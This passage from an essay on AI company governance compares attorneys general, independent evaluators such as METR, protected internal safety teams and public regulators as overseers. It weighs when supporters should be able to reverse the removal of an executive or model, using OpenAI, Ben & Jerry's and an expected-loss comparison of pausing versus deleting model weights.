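The attorneys general are in a better position because they do not depend on OpenAI's engineers. They can step in if the foundation appoints or keeps directors who act against the mission, and they have already forced the company to change one major plan. But Fried and Reiter doubt that they have the will, resources or political influence to supervise the company closely, and nobody else could easily go to court if they failed to do so.

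### Evaluators who can publish but not remove

Some outsiders see more of an AI company than any attorney general does but have no power to stop it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. METR cannot dismiss an executive or withdraw a model.

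A published finding is nevertheless hard to undo, because employees who can force a board to reverse a dismissal cannot make readers forget a report. An independent report could also help with a problem OpenAI's board faced, which was that it had evidence it could not publish without exposing its sources. If an outside evaluator had already documented a fault, a board could cite the report, and staff would not have to take the directors' word for it. METR's main weakness is that it needs the company's cooperation to learn anything new.

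An overseer also needs reliable information from inside the company. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined how OpenAI's safety teams reported dangers at the time. One team tested models and reported to an advisory group, appointed by the chief executive, that decided what to pass on to the leadership and the board. The board therefore relied on the chief executive's appointees for information that might lead it to overrule the chief executive.

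Caputo's remedy copies independent public agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would have to approve appointments to the safety teams, members would have protection against dismissal, and a separate fund would pay them whether or not the company grew. This would help a board know when to act, and in Aghion and Tirole's model such knowledge is the main source of real authority. But protected teams can obstruct good decisions as well as bad ones, and the money they spend is not available for anything else. Caputo accepts these drawbacks and still thinks that companies need outside regulation.

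### Would public regulators do better?

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats on OpenAI's board when Altman returned. In The Economist in May 2024, they concluded from their experience that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives, and that governments should regulate AI companies.

Their experience supports the first half of this, with one qualification. The directors who dismissed Altman gave way because they depended on people who stood to profit or who believed that the company would collapse, not because they wanted to profit themselves. A regulator does not have that problem, since it would keep operating if OpenAI's engineers resigned.

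But the governments that Toner and McCauley want to rely on can back down to win votes, as they did over saccharin and TikTok, just as boards can back down for money. Still, the orders against ChatGPT and Cruise kept both products off the market until officials allowed them back. The evidence therefore supports giving public bodies some of the companies' power to remove systems, provided that these bodies' orders stay in force by default. It does not show that a public overseer is safe from reversal simply because it is public.

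The attorneys general's involvement with OpenAI suggests that oversight should combine insiders with public officials. OpenAI's charity might well have given up control of the business if only its own directors had been involved, but public officials without inside knowledge could not have run its safety committee.

### The case for keeping removals reversible

Many of an overseer's decisions do not deserve to last, contrary to the assumption so far. Directors and officials can be ignorant, hasty or vindictive, and people who work with an executive or use a product often know things that the directors and officials do not. OpenAI's directors acted partly on accusations that nobody had checked. A judge found that the US government's wider ban on Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. If nobody could undo a removal, decisions like these would be permanent, and the power to make them would attract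 people who wanted to misuse it.

Fear of reversal can also improve decisions. A board that knows its staff might revolt, but that a good case might prevent it, has a reason to gather evidence, consult people and explain itself. It would have less reason to do so if its decision could not be reversed, or if it expected a reversal whatever it did.

Fried and Reiter make the most developed argument against overseers whom nobody can dismiss. They call such overseers "self-appointed mission guardians", meaning people who choose their own successors and may sacrifice investors' money for a mission. They argue that these guardians may do too much, in addition to the usual complaint that they give in to pressure and do too little. Their main example of a guardian doing too much comes from an ice cream company.

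When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that a group of independent directors would protect the brand's social mission. For two decades the two sides settled their conflicts privately. In July 2021, against Unilever's wishes, the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several US states sold their Unilever securities, lawsuits followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. In 2022 Unilever gave the Israeli company what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The directors had harmed investors and brought about the opposite of what they wanted.

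Fried and Reiter call the danger of this double failure "Ben & Jerry's risk" and see it at OpenAI too. Altman's dismissal nearly wiped out the investors, yet he stayed, and researchers known for caution later left, some to found competitors. Of the three companies they know of with such guardians, only Anthropic has avoided a collapse of this kind. They suggest this may be because a large majority of its stockholders can dismiss the trustees. They call this power to remove the overseer a "kill switch", and expect investors to use it when the directors the trustees chose behave unreasonably, but not when humanity is really in danger.

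Fried and Reiter acknowledge that two failures are a small sample, and Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected with one of the disputes. More importantly, both cases fit another explanation, which is that the guardians had enough authority to make a decision but not enough to keep it in force. Unilever undid one decision and OpenAI's staff undid the other, and the reversals produced the opposite of what the guardians wanted. Such an overseer could be given less formal power, as Fried and Reiter recommend, or more real power, so that its decisions last. The two cases don't show which is better. The harm to investors does count against giving the overseer more real power, because much of that harm came from the decisions themselves and would probably have been greater if the decisions had lasted.

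Their confidence that investors would leave the kill switch alone in a real emergency also assumes that investors would recognise one. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter against the board without having seen its evidence, though they were much closer to the technology than most shareholders are.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng (2023) defended those employees in *What's Next for OpenAI*, a letter to readers of his AI newsletter, The Batch. He wrote that it would normally be "a sign of awful governance" for a dismissed chief executive to rally employees against the board and get the job back. But he thought the board had nearly destroyed a great deal of value "for no apparent reason", so he was glad the employees had helped reverse the decision. He hoped employees everywhere would feel encouraged to speak up.

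Ng wrote within days, before the public had seen any of the directors' evidence. Since the directors did have reasons, his letter is partly an argument for publishing them. It also raises the harder problem that employees must act on what they know at the time. A rule requiring them to trust any board that kept its reasons to itself would protect incompetent boards as well as careful ones.

### When supporters' power is a safeguard

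Supporters' ability to undo a removal can therefore be good or bad, depending on the supporters and the decision. Four questions help tell these cases apart.

1. Are the supporters informed? Like the human in the off-switch game, they improve a decision only if they bring new information to it. They must know something that the overseer missed, and they must also have seen the overseer's reasons.
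2. Do they bear the risks? People who will suffer if they are wrong have a reason to be careful and a strong claim to decide for themselves.
3. Do they profit from continuing? Profit does not make them wrong, but it makes their opposition weaker evidence that the overseer is.
4. Can the overseer revisit the decision later? If so, supporters can wait and argue. If not, they need a hearing beforehand.

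| Supporters | Informed? | Bear the risks? | Profit? | Could the removal be revisited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saccharin users, 1977 | Partly, through wide publicity | Yes, mostly themselves | No, but the industry did | Yes |
| OpenAI's staff, 2023 | About the company, but not the board's evidence | Their jobs, but only part of any risk from AI | Many did | Only while the staff stayed together |
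| GPT-4o's users, 2026 | About their own use, but less about its failures with others | Partly | No | Yes, while the weights exist |

The saccharin users have the strongest case, because someone who accepts a small risk of cancer for a sweeter drink mainly endangers herself. A company that wants to keep a model capable of attacking power grids has a much weaker one, because most of the people it endangers do not work there or own its shares. OpenAI's staff are the hardest to judge. They had good reason to demand an explanation, but their share sale and their ignorance of the evidence make the speed of the reversal hard to defend. Suspending Altman until an independent review was complete would have answered their complaint about secrecy without requiring them to accept the dismissal.

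### A pause and a deletion

The fourth question matters most when the overseer is choosing between pausing a model and deleting its weights. Suppose the overseer thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Letting a dangerous model run causes a loss of 100, and deleting a safe one causes a loss of 50. A two-month pause causes a loss of 2 and gives investigators time to find out whether the model is dangerous.

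Leaving the model running has an expected loss of 80, and deleting it has an expected loss of 10. Pausing it has a loss of only 2 if the model stays paused. But if supporters or thieves get it running again during the two-month pause with probability *q*, and a dangerous model then does its full damage, the expected loss from pausing is 2 + 80*q*. Pausing is better than deleting only if *q* is below 10 percent. If the chance that the model is dangerous is 30 percent instead of 80, the expected loss is 35 for deleting it and 30 for leaving it running, so pausing is the best choice even if *q* is as high as 90 percent.

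This gives an overseer a good reason to make pauses hard to break. Supporters lose relatively little from a two-month pause and can use the time to present evidence, whereas an early restart could do irreparable harm. An overseer that cannot rely on a pause may also feel forced to delete a model that further tests would have cleared, so supporters who value the model have a reason to respect the pause.

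However, a pause must not become permanent by neglect. Cruise's suspension was reversible, but its driverless taxis never returned and the business closed. During a pause, staff leave and customers find other products. An overseer should therefore set an end date and have to publish its reasons for any extension. If it does nothing by that date, the outcome should depend on the danger. A model that gives poor advice could come back automatically, but one that might help to cause a catastrophe should stay off until somebody has shown that it is safe.

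Deletion calls for the opposite treatment, with objections heard before the overseer acts, because nobody can correct a mistaken deletion of the last copy. The overseer should pause the model, announce the planned deletion, disclose as much evidence as it safely can, and get the agreement of a second body that does not depend on the same people. It should skip these steps only if it has strong evidence of danger and good reason to think the pause will fail, for instance because someone is already trying to steal the weights.

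The request that OpenAI at least promise not to delete GPT-4o fits this distinction. If OpenAI stored the weights securely, the model would stay retired and the decision could still be corrected, but OpenAI would have to guard the weights for as long as they exist.
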